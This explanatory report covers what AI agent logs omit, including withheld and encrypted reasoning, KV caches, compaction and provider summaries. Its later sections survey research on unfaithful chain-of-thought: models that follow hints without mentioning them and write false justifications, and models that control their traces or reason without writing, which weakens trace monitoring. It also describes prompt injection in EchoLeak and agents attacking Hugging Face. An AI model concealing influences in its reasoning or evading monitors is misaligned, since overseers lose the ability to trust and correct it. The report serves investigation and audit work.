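# What an AI agent's message log leaves out: withheld reasoning, cached activations and latent state

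## What an agent computes and what its log records

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model produces text, the program acts on it by running a search or a command, and the model then continues from the result. Most agents leave a message log, which is a stored record of the text and tool calls that passed between the agent, its users, its tools and any other agents. Anyone who later asks why an agent did something usually starts from that log, but it may omit pages of reasoning that the model generated. The model also computed many thousands of numbers for every piece of text, and almost nobody keeps them. Some of this missing material is permanently lost, some can be recomputed by a person with the right model, and some is stored on a provider's servers in a form that nobody can read.

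### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, usually shorter than a word and longer than a letter, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, takes examples from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to predict the next token from the tokens so far. The weights don't change while the model is in use, and two people talking to the same version share them, so any difference between their conversations must come from something else.

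Each prediction takes a forward pass. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the ones below. The lists are called activations. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each list has 768 numbers. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) calls the lists hidden states and gives their typical length in large models as one thousand to ten thousand numbers. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary.

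Most of the work inside a layer handles one token at a time. Attention is the only operation that makes tokens depend on one another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. From each token's activations, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the newest token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token, and turns those scores into proportions that sum to one. Then it adds up the values, weighted by those proportions, and feeds the result into the newest token's activations. A city name early in a prompt can therefore affect a word that the model produces much later.

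Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot change its activations, including its keys and values. Serving software therefore stores them in memory, in the KV cache, and adds only each new token's keys and values (18,432 numbers per token in GPT-2 small).

The last step is sampling. Krishnamurthy gives a toy case in which the prompt is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three words. The model's scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, and the software draws one word at random with those odds. Before this calculation, the software divides the scores by a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the leading word more strongly, and a high one evens out the odds. The software appends only the drawn token to the text and repeats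 the procedure, so a reader who finds "cat" in a log cannot see that "ball" had almost one chance in four.

Many current models generate reasoning before they answer. The raw reasoning trace is the full, unedited text of that reasoning. The software samples its tokens in the same way as the answer's tokens and stores their keys and values in the same cache, so they influence the answer just as the user's words do. The provider decides how much of the trace, if any, to send to anyone outside.

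### Two turns of a small agent

Suppose an agent has one tool, a weather lookup, and a user asks about the weather in Paris. This example comes from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for how software records its own activity. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanics of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same mechanics apply to this example. A turn here means one request to the model and its reply, though Bolin uses the word for everything from the user's question to the final answer.

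In the first turn, the agent's software assembles a prompt that contains much more than the few words the user typed. In Codex, the prompt begins with a system message that OpenAI's server controls, followed by the tool definitions, the developer's instructions, notes on permissions and the working directory, and finally the user's question. The model processes all of this, generates some reasoning and a request to call the weather tool with "Paris" as the location, then stops. The agent's software runs the tool and gets back "rainy, 57°F".

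For the second turn, the software appends the call and its result to the prompt and sends everything again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin says this is deliberate, because it lets the provider reuse cached computation for the unchanged part. The model then reports rain and 57°F. It makes no further tool call, so the loop ends.

| Moment | What exists | Does the message log keep it? |
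|---|---|---|
| First request | The user's question | Yes |
| | The application's instructions and tool definitions | Sometimes |
| | The provider's own system message | Usually not |
| First forward passes | Activations; keys and values in the KV cache | No |
| | Probabilities of the tokens that sampling passed over | Rarely |
| First reply | Raw reasoning trace | Usually not, though perhaps a summary |
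| | The tool call and its arguments | Usually |
| Tool run | The result that goes back to the model | Usually |
| | Whatever the tool did to produce it | Only if the tool has its own log |
| Second forward passes | New activations; a longer KV cache | No |
| Second reply | Any further reasoning | Usually not, though perhaps a summary |
| | The answer | Yes |

Bolin shows the data Codex sends back after its first tool call. In place of the reasoning, the data contains a short summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

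A log can also hold more of a conversation than the model is working from. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces the earlier items in the model's input with a shorter, partly encrypted list, but the user can still scroll up through the whole exchange.

### Four records that all go by the name of logs

The chat the user sees is the least detailed of these records. It contains the question, the answer and perhaps a line showing that a tool ran.

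The application's record of requests and responses is often fuller than the chat, but OpenTelemetry makes the text of messages, the system instructions and the tool definitions opt-in, and warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. It tells developers to record the model's name, the temperature and the token counts as standard. An application that follows those defaults can therefore have a record showing 100 input tokens and 180 output tokens but none of the text. "Message log" can refer to either the chat or the application's record, so it is worth finding out early which one is available.

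The provider's own trace can include the raw reasoning, but outsiders seldom see such a trace. An exception came after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises, which gave them access to about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another. Providers also delete such traces after a time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no retention.

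A saved copy of a model's internal state contains no text. OpenAI's prompt cache, a common example, stores keys and values but, according to the company's documentation, not "the tokens themselves". For recent models, the customer can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. The cache was designed to make repeated requests cheaper and faster, not as evidence. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can deliberately save activations and keep them for as long as they have the disk space.

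"Full logs" could mean any of these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists what logs should contain: inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should include the plans the agent rejected as well as the one it followed. Most message logs do not meet this standard.

### Effective state

Some missing items matter more than others. An investigator would most like to have the agent's effective state, which is the information that, together with the model's weights and future inputs, determines the probabilities of the agent's next outputs. Two agents with the same weights and effective state will respond to the same inputs with the same probabilities, even if their histories differ.

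For a standard language model, Pakniyat proves that the KV cache serves as such a state. The argument has two steps. Appending a token leaves the activations of all earlier tokens unchanged in every layer, because attention gives later tokens a weight of exactly zero and every other operation treats each token separately. It follows that the cache after *n* tokens, written Xₙ, and the incoming token *w* are enough to compute everything that comes next:

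Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w)  and  z = η(Xₙ, w)

Here φ is the rule that extends the cache, and η is the rule that computes z, the scores for the next token. These scores equal those the model would produce by reprocessing the whole text from the beginning.

The sequence of tokens is an effective state too, since the model can rebuild the cache from it. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) calls the cache "an alternative representation of the past". In a standard model, the cache contains nothing about the past that the tokens and the weights do not already determine, so it is not a second, hidden memory. A message log usually falls short of the effective state because it omits tokens from the system message, the tool definitions and, above all, the reasoning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with security incidents involving agents, defines an agent's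 context as all the tokens available to the model and urges investigators to collect as much of it as they can, which is the right thing to collect given Pakniyat's result.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and covers one kind of model. Real hardware rounds its numbers, and some newer designs carry activations forward from step to step without writing any tokens, so the text no longer determines the state. In Pakniyat's account, when the text exceeds the context window (the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once), the oldest tokens drop out and the model computes afresh from the rest, so the dropped tokens lose all influence. Krishnamurthy notes that the hidden states of the remaining tokens can still carry information from the dropped ones. This happens when a system discards old text but keeps the keys and values computed for later tokens while that text was still there.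 Replaying only the surviving text then gives different numbers.

An agent's effective state includes the model's effective state, the temperature, which changes the probability of each possible next token, and the rules by which the software trims the prompt. It does not include a file on disk that the agent has not yet opened. Pakniyat treats a tool call as a pause in generation, after which outside text joins the prompt, and on that view the file is a future input. The effective state determines the probability of each possible next token, but not which one the software draws.

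### Recorded, recomputable, readable

For any item in the table above, we can ask whether anyone stored it, whether someone with the model and the surviving record can recompute it, and whether a person can read and understand it. People tend to confuse these questions, but their answers can differ for the same item.

OpenAI's prompt cache records the full state while an entry lasts, but as arrays of numbers that a person can't understand by looking at them.

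Suppose the Paris agent runs on a model with public weights, and its operator saved every token but no activations. The operator can still recompute the activations by running the same tokens through the same model.

The raw reasoning trace behind the weather lookup is in plain English, so people can read it. If the provider deleted it, though, it may be impossible to recompute. Asking the same question again draws a new sample, and the new reasoning may reach the same tool call by a different route. Some services accept a seed, a number that sets the random draws, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

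The answers depend on who is asking and when. OpenAI can recompute activations for its own models, but its customers cannot because they do not have the weights. A cache entry may be gone within an hour.

Incident investigators need those answers most urgently. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could extract confidential data. Public accounts establish what happened, but not whether the model failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or told them apart and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues want the reasoning trace to settle that question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also asked that investigators be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For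 auditors, the same questions arise from the law. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow the automatic recording of events, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's actions may leave no trace except in its own log, so an auditor has to know what that log omits. Philosophers ask whether complete logs from every member would fully explain what a group of agents does. The answer depends largely on what "complete" means. If adding the reasoning traces explains whatever was left over, the cause was a gap in the record rather than a property of the group.

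## Finding the reasoning a provider withheld

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning traces of their current models, but their responses contain some sign of the reasoning: a summary, a long string of unreadable characters, or just a number in a billing field. Someone with a stored response can usually tell which of these it contains. They can read a summary, ask the provider for the reasoning behind an unreadable string, or use the number to estimate how much reasoning there was.

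### What each provider returns

An agent's software sends requests to the model through the provider's API, which returns responses made up of named fields. OpenAI's current developer guide covers GPT-6.2, Anthropic's *Thinking* covers Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's *Gemini thinking* covers Gemini 4. For comparison, *Thinking Mode* describes the API of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

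| Provider | Readable reasoning | Encrypted copy | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `summary`, if the customer asked for one | `encrypted_content`, when OpenAI isn't storing the response | Under `output_tokens_details`; part of the output total |
| Anthropic | `thinking`, a summary, empty by default on recent models | `signature` | Part of `output_tokens` |
| Google | `summary`, if the customer asked for one | `signature` or `thought_signature` | `total_thought_tokens` or `thoughtsTokenCount`; separate from the output total |
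| DeepSeek | `reasoning_content`, the raw trace | None needed | Anyone can count the tokens in the text |

The readable reasoning that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return is a summary. Anthropic names its field `thinking`, but a different model writes the text in it, and no setting returns the full trace. OpenAI's sample summary begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question", which a reader could easily mistake for the model's own reasoning.

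How much reasoning a log contains depends partly on the model's version. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. A log from early 2025 may therefore contain a raw trace that is missing from the same application's log a year later. Anthropic's newest models return a blank summary unless the customer requests one. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes finding a 600-character signature with no text beside it in the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

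Some Claude models also write short progress notes for the person watching the agent, and these come back in the same kind of block as reasoning. One of Anthropic's examples reads "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." If the customer asked for summaries, an investigator can't tell from the response whether a block contains such a note or summarised reasoning, and may quote a note as the model's private thinking.

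Organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines can get the full raw trace, but it may be mixed in with the answer. The *Reasoning Parser* in LightLLM, a program for serving such models, has a setting that either puts the reasoning in its own field or merges it with the answer. In a log made with the merged setting, an answer that seems rambling may contain the raw trace.

A response with no reasoning field is harder to interpret. The model may have skipped reasoning, as recent Claude models can on simple requests, or the logging software may have removed the field. Pipecat, a framework for building agents, has a logging function that replaces Google's encrypted block with three dots. A developer reports on Google's developer forum (*Gemini 3 Flash Preview*) that a session database appeared to strip the blocks before saving, so the agent crashed when it reloaded the conversation.

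Nobody can turn off thought signatures on Gemini 3 and later models, according to *사고 서명*, the Korean edition of Google Cloud's guide to them. If a log shows a Gemini 3 tool call with no signature, something between the provider and the log probably removed it. There are two exceptions. When the model makes several calls at once, only the first carries a signature. Developers also sometimes insert a call that the model never made. Google's *Thought signatures* tells them to fill the signature field of such a call with a dummy value such as `skip_thought_signature_validator`. A call with that value has no withheld reasoning to find, because Gemini did not produce it.

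### A short summary and a large count

Suppose a log contains a 180-word summary, and the usage field for the same response shows 12,000 reasoning tokens. English prose has about four tokens for every three words, so the summary is roughly 240 tokens long, or 2% of the reasoning token count.

The log therefore lacks nearly all of the text the model generated before answering. The whole trace would run to about 9,000 words if it were ordinary prose, so the summary can't be treated as a lightly edited transcript, and it is reasonable to ask the provider for the rest.

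The summary may omit much less than 98% of the information. A trace can repeat itself, draft the same code four times or check one sum by several methods, and a short summary might cover all of that fairly. We also can't conclude from the ratio that anyone hid anything, since a provider's summariser will shorten harmless reasoning too. Nor can we tell from a word count whether the 180 words are accurate. The conversion from tokens to words is also rough, because code and mathematics use more tokens per word than prose does.

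Such a ratio depends on what the provider's output count covers. OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in the output total, so a response with 12,400 output tokens and 12,000 reasoning tokens has at most 400 tokens of visible text. Google counts them separately. Its sample response lists 62 input tokens, 171 output tokens and 297 thought tokens, which add up to the stated total of 530. Subtracting thought tokens from output tokens, as one would with OpenAI's figures, would give a negative number here. Where a Claude log gives only the output total, an investigator can subtract the tokens in the visible answer and tool calls, but the remainder will include any progress notes at their full length.

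OpenAI's "pro" mode "aggregates the model work performed" for an answer, so 12,000 tokens may not be the length of one continuous trace. A response can also have a large token count but an empty answer, because a model that reaches its token limit while reasoning stops before it writes one. The customer still pays for the reasoning.

Reasoning token counts are most useful for comparing steps. If an agent used about 300 reasoning tokens before each of nine tool calls and 12,000 before the tenth, the trace before the tenth is probably the one an investigator should request. If the usage fields are missing, the size of the encrypted blocks can give a rougher measure. Google Cloud's guide says a signature's size grows with the number of reasoning tokens, and *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, reports the same pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic.

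A token count can reveal something about the content of the reasoning if the possible explanations predict very different amounts of it. Green gave a model a task that was short if a hidden value was 0 and long if it was 1, and could then infer the value from how much the model reasoned. In few real incidents do the explanations differ this clearly. An agent that used 12,000 reasoning tokens could just as well have been planning to evade a rule as struggling to understand it.

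### Who can obtain the raw trace

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record the whole reasoning trace, and DeepSeek's API customers receive it as text. Customers of the other three companies can do little to obtain it through the API. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before providing even summaries for the latest models. McCanna reads Anthropic's documentation as offering the full text only under an enterprise agreement. Otherwise, a customer can ask the provider, which may have deleted its copy, or rely on the few outside assessors to whom providers have given access.

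Asking the model to repeat its reasoning is a poor substitute for the withheld original. On several current Claude models, Anthropic may refuse such a request and label the refusal `reasoning_extraction`. Any reply would be newly generated, and the investigator could not compare it with the original.

The encrypted blocks in the customer's own log may help an investigator recover the withheld reasoning. Anthropic's servers decrypt a block whenever the customer sends it back, so the company could read a preserved block even if it kept no copy itself. Google Cloud's signatures never expire. A provider may refuse to decrypt a block for an investigation, but an investigator can only ask if the customer has kept the block.

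### Why an encrypted block travels through the customer's software

It seems odd for a company to send its customers text that they can't read and then ask for it back. The reason lies in how an agent uses tools. Google's guide gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check flight AA100 and, if the flight is delayed, to book a taxi for two hours before departure:

1. The agent's software sends the request to Google, along with descriptions of the two tools.
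2. The model reasons about the request and asks to check the flight. Google's server returns that tool call with an encrypted block, which the guide labels Signature A, and keeps no record of the conversation.
3. The agent's software runs the tool and learns that the flight is delayed until 12 PM.
4. The software sends everything again: the user's request, the tool call with Signature A still attached, and the flight's status.
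5. The server recovers the earlier reasoning from Signature A, and the model continues from there. It asks for a taxi at 10 AM, and the server returns this call with Signature B.
6. The software books the taxi and sends the whole history once more, with both signatures. The model writes its final answer.

If the software omits Signature A at step 4, a Gemini 3 model returns an error. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the signature to a "save state", without which the model "forgets" why it wanted the flight's status. Without its earlier reasoning tokens, the model would resume from a different effective state.

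OpenAI and Google also offer to store the conversation themselves. The customer then sends only an identifier for the previous response, and the server retrieves the reasoning. But some customers have agreements under which the provider retains nothing. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* presents encrypted reasoning as a way to serve customers who can't use stored conversations. The customer keeps an encrypted copy and sends it back with the next request, so the model can use the earlier reasoning without the provider storing it or the customer being able to read it.

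These blocks contain reasoning text, or something close to it. OpenAI describes the contents as encrypted reasoning tokens and Anthropic describes them as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, so neither block is a saved KV cache. Google describes its version less precisely, as "an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state". Green found nothing in Anthropic's blocks that looked like a digital signature, despite the name "signature", though any change to a block did produce an error.

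An encrypted block records part of the effective state, but only the provider can read it. When Anthropic's model receives a block back, it works from the full reasoning encrypted inside it, while a reader of the log sees only the accompanying summary, if there is one.

### When the model loses its earlier reasoning

A model may not receive the contents of an encrypted block in a request, because providers discard some of these blocks before the model runs. Their rules for doing this have changed during 2026.

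OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 used reasoning only within the current turn, which runs from the user's message to the final answer. When the user wrote again, the model saw the earlier messages but not the reasoning behind them. The GPT-5.6 models keep earlier reasoning by default, and on supported models the customer can choose. If the log preserves the response's `reasoning.context` field, a reader can see which rule applied (`current_turn` or `all_turns`).

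OpenAI also removes reasoning if the customer edits earlier parts of the conversation, switches to another family of models or to a less capable model, or moves the conversation to another organisation. A field called `input_transformations` gives the reason for each removal. For example, `prefix_mismatch` means someone inserted or rewrote earlier material, such as a tool result. An investigator can use this as evidence that the history changed after the model last reasoned about it.

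Anthropic's recent models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and its predecessors keep only the current turn's. Switching models can also make earlier reasoning unavailable. If an agent examines a program with Claude Fable 5.2 and then hands the repair to Claude Opus 5.5, Opus can't read Fable's reasoning blocks. It starts the repair with only the visible messages, even though the log of the second request still contains every block.

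Gemini has kept earlier reasoning by default since Gemini 3.5 Flash if the customer sends the signatures back, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*. If the history, model or project doesn't match, the service drops the reasoning, but the request still succeeds. DeepSeek requires the customer to send back reasoning that led to a tool call in all later turns, and its API ignores any other reasoning the customer returns.

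Anthropic bills the reasoning it keeps as input tokens in later requests, so an input token count well above the length of the visible history suggests that the model still had its earlier reasoning. Long system instructions or tool definitions also raise the count, so an investigator needs to rule those out first.

### Compaction and other inputs the log may lack

Keeping reasoning from every turn fills the context window sooner, and a long task will eventually reach the limit. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier history with a shorter version, as in Codex. OpenAI's API can do this automatically or on request. If the shorter version is encrypted, the customer stores a history that nobody outside OpenAI can read.

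Compaction can make a message log misleading in two ways. First, the log may contain an instruction that the agent could no longer see. Suppose a user tells an agent in the twelfth message never to delete files in a certain folder, and the agent deletes one after two hundred messages. The agent appears to have disobeyed, but if compaction took place in between, the instruction may not have survived. Second, the agent may act on information that appears nowhere in the log, because an encrypted replacement may carry forward a conclusion from its hidden reasoning.

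The best evidence of compaction is the item that replaced the earlier history, if the application stored what it sent. Otherwise, the input token counts may show it. If one request in what the user saw as a single conversation has 180,000 input tokens and the next has 22,000, something removed most of the history. An investigator can read an unencrypted replacement to see what survived, but can establish only when the history changed if the replacement is encrypted.

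Several other inputs can be missing even from a conversation that never needed compaction:

- **Earlier messages.** When the provider stores the conversation, the application's record of a request may consist of "Now patch the bug and explain the change" and an identifier. The rest is on the provider's server, and the customer should retrieve it while the provider still has it.
- **Stored memories.** Some agents save facts from one conversation for use in another. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for agent memories describes them as separate records, each with its own scope and an optional expiry date. An agent that mentions something absent from the log may have taken it from such a record.
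- **Settings that become text.** Anthropic writes the reasoning settings into the prompt, including how much effort the model should make. Two requests with identical messages can therefore give the model different input. OpenAI lets customers change the effort partway through a conversation, but later responses still report the original setting. A log can show "low" for a response that the model produced at "high".
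- **The provider's own instructions.** These vary by product. Green concluded from his tests that OpenAI and Anthropic add no system message when software calls their APIs directly, although their chat products have one, as does Codex.

The provider is the only reliable source for the last of these, because a model asked about its instructions may make them up. Green found that GPT and Claude models would readily say they had a system prompt when they had none, and would invent a plausible one if he pressed them.

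### The reasons for withholding and the objections

One reason providers withhold reasoning is commercial. A rival can train its own model on another model's reasoning, a technique known as distillation, and so cheaply acquire some of its ability. OpenAI removes reasoning when a customer switches organisations or moves to a weaker model, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. In its guide, Anthropic says only that summaries prevent "misuse".

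Providers also worry about leaks. A model may reason about anything in its prompt, including instructions that a developer has told it to keep from users, so showing users the raw trace could reveal what the answer left out. Encryption reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could expose the contents of encrypted blocks, some of which held credentials and personal data. The providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working, according to Willison (2026) in a post of the same title. Anyone storing such blocks should protect them as carefully as plain text.

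When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it gave another reason for hiding the trace. The company wanted to read the trace for signs of manipulation or other bad behaviour, which works only if it hasn't trained the model to make the trace look good. If customers could read every trace, they would complain about rude, strange or alarming passages, and the company would be under pressure to train these away. The model might then learn to write more presentable reasoning without behaving any better. Hiding the trace removes that pressure, and a separate model can write a presentable summary without affecting the original.

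In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, a Hacker News discussion from June 2026, users objected to paying for text they can't inspect. One wondered whether Anthropic also wanted to avoid responsibility for text that nobody had vetted. Google advises developers to study the thought summaries when their agents go wrong, but if a summary omits the faulty step, the developer has nothing further to study. Customers can't verify the bill either, since the company that charges for the hidden tokens also counts them.

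Auditors have a stronger objection, because their work depends on evidence that only the provider can read. EchoLeak left open whether the model recognised the attack. On a question like that, a summary written by the provider's own software is weak evidence, because the answer could embarrass the provider. The reasons for withholding the trace also apply less to auditors than to the public, since an auditor bound by confidentiality isn't a rival and needn't publish anyone's secrets. The argument about pressure on the trace still has some force, because a company might respond to a damaging audit by training its models to write more innocent-looking reasoning. But that risk is a much stronger reason to forbid such training than to keep auditors from reading the trace.

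## Judging what a reasoning summary or full written trace leaves out

An auditor who has only a reasoning summary may be missing information because the summariser dropped or altered something in the raw trace, or because the raw trace never contained everything that led to the answer. Researchers have studied in some detail what raw traces omit, but they have hardly measured what summaries omit, largely because outsiders rarely see both a raw trace and its summary.

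### From the raw trace to the summary

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* directly compares providers' summaries with the reasoning behind them. The sample is small, with 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, all on problems from AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition. To be more confident that they had the whole text, the researchers kept only traces whose length was within 5% of the token count the API reported. They used language models to flag possible discrepancies and also inspected every pair themselves.

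For the Claude models, the hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. One summary covered only the end of the trace, where the model was deciding how to format its answer, and contained no mathematics. In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, perhaps because it remembered problems that had been public for more than a year. A derivation written after the answer may not be how the model found it, and an investigator who read a summary containing only the derivation wouldn't know that the answer came first.

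The researchers suggest that a weaker model was summarising a stronger one's work, which would fit these errors. But 33 traces on competition mathematics can't provide an error rate for an agent that makes two hundred tool calls, and they were looking for striking cases rather than scoring each summary on what it dropped. Little else has been measured, so an investigator has no good basis yet for saying that a provider's summaries are, for example, 90% complete.

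Some log entries have no reasoning summary to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found up to 80% of reasoning summaries missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A reader can still use the token count to tell whether the model reasoned.

When a log has neither a trace nor a summary, people tend to treat the explanation in the answer as the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested this assumption by giving open-weight models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the trace acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer didn't. The figure was above 90% for Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, though some of Step-3.5-Flash's omissions came from answers that were cut short. An answer differs from a provider's summary, but both are shorter texts meant for the user, and these answers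 often omitted the influence an investigator would be looking for.

### From the computation to the raw trace

Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. They usually can't check this against the model's computation, so they introduce a cause whose effect on the answer they can measure, then see whether the trace mentions it.

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that change their answers. It used multiple-choice questions and two models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Suppose a model answers D to a question, then answers C when the same question comes with a hint pointing to C. The hint very probably caused the change, so a faithful trace should mention it. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or invented metadata that contained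 the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer, which the model could then decide whether to use. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong.

When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. For the group that included the unauthorised-access hint, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Traces that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. Both models also seemed less faithful on harder questions.

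Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its trace would write a more faithful one. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of their traces. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

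An investigator can't conclude that an influence was absent just because a trace doesn't mention it. The exact percentages are less certain, because Anthropic describes its scenarios as somewhat contrived and notes that the questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning.

Anthropic later reported that its newer models used such hints so rarely that the test was no longer informative. But when researchers reran it in 2026 on thirty models from several companies, all of them still followed wrong hints some of the time, and all were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one. Part of that difference came from the test's design. The researchers could test correct hints only on questions the model had previously got wrong, and models often get such questions right on a second attempt without help. When the researchers dropped the questions that models got right this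 way, the median gap fell from 34 percentage points to 19.

The rerun didn't reproduce the 2025 figures for R1. Part of the reason may be that a language model judges whether each trace acknowledges the hint, and an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, found much less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts. An investigator therefore shouldn't apply 25% or 39% to a log as if it were a fixed rate.

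The GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, but the researchers could read only summaries of their reasoning. The models may have left the hints out of their reasoning, or the summariser may have dropped them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, which used raw traces, classed only 11.8% of cases as unacknowledged, though with different models and a different test. The problem persists in the newest models. OpenAI, which can read its own models' traces, gave GPT-6 Astra health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted the model's answers, but the traces contained what looked like independent reasons for them.

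### How far a model can control its trace

A model might leave something out of its trace without trying to conceal it. A model that could write a misleading trace on purpose, or when told to, would be more worrying. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of that ability on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. A model's score was the share of its traces that complied.

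*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports tests of thirteen models on instructions about how to reason, such as working through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions like the genetics one only 5% of the time. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. They followed instructions better in their answers than in their reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

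These results were good news for anyone relying on traces, but they no longer hold for OpenAI's newest models. In September, OpenAI reported that in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for an official's name. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the correct answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, compliance rose from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, though Astra's control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.

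Writing in lowercase on request is very different from concealing a plan, and OpenAI calls the test a practical proxy. The scores measure an ability that a deceptive model could use, not how often any model uses it. Still, an investigator should now check which model wrote a trace and whether any of its instructions concerned the reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra's traces reveal misbehaviour less often than Sol's.

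### What models can do without writing

Astra named the official without writing a word of relevant reasoning, so the work must have happened in its activations. To judge what a trace might omit, it helps to know how much a model can do that way. *Think Fast*, by Gould and colleagues (2026), measures this in human working time. The models have to answer without writing any reasoning, in most of the benchmarks with a single token. Each question comes with an estimate of how long it would take a person. The researchers then fit a curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

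p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.5, *h* was about 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

The method worked poorly for GPT-6 Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Because Astra failed so few long tasks, its fitted horizon was 2.5 hours with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. A critic replied that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every such task, and that the data support little more than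 "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The UK AI Security Institute separately measured 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Astra's estimated chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no cut-off at the 19-minute time horizon. With the estimated *k* of about 0.55, Astra would have an 80% chance on a task that takes a person a minute and a half, and about a 26% chance on one that takes two hours. A single horizon also averages over different abilities. Astra's was around 24 minutes on competition mathematics but only 15 seconds on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle played on a grid. It made no errors when following a chain of up to ten lookups, but solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles.

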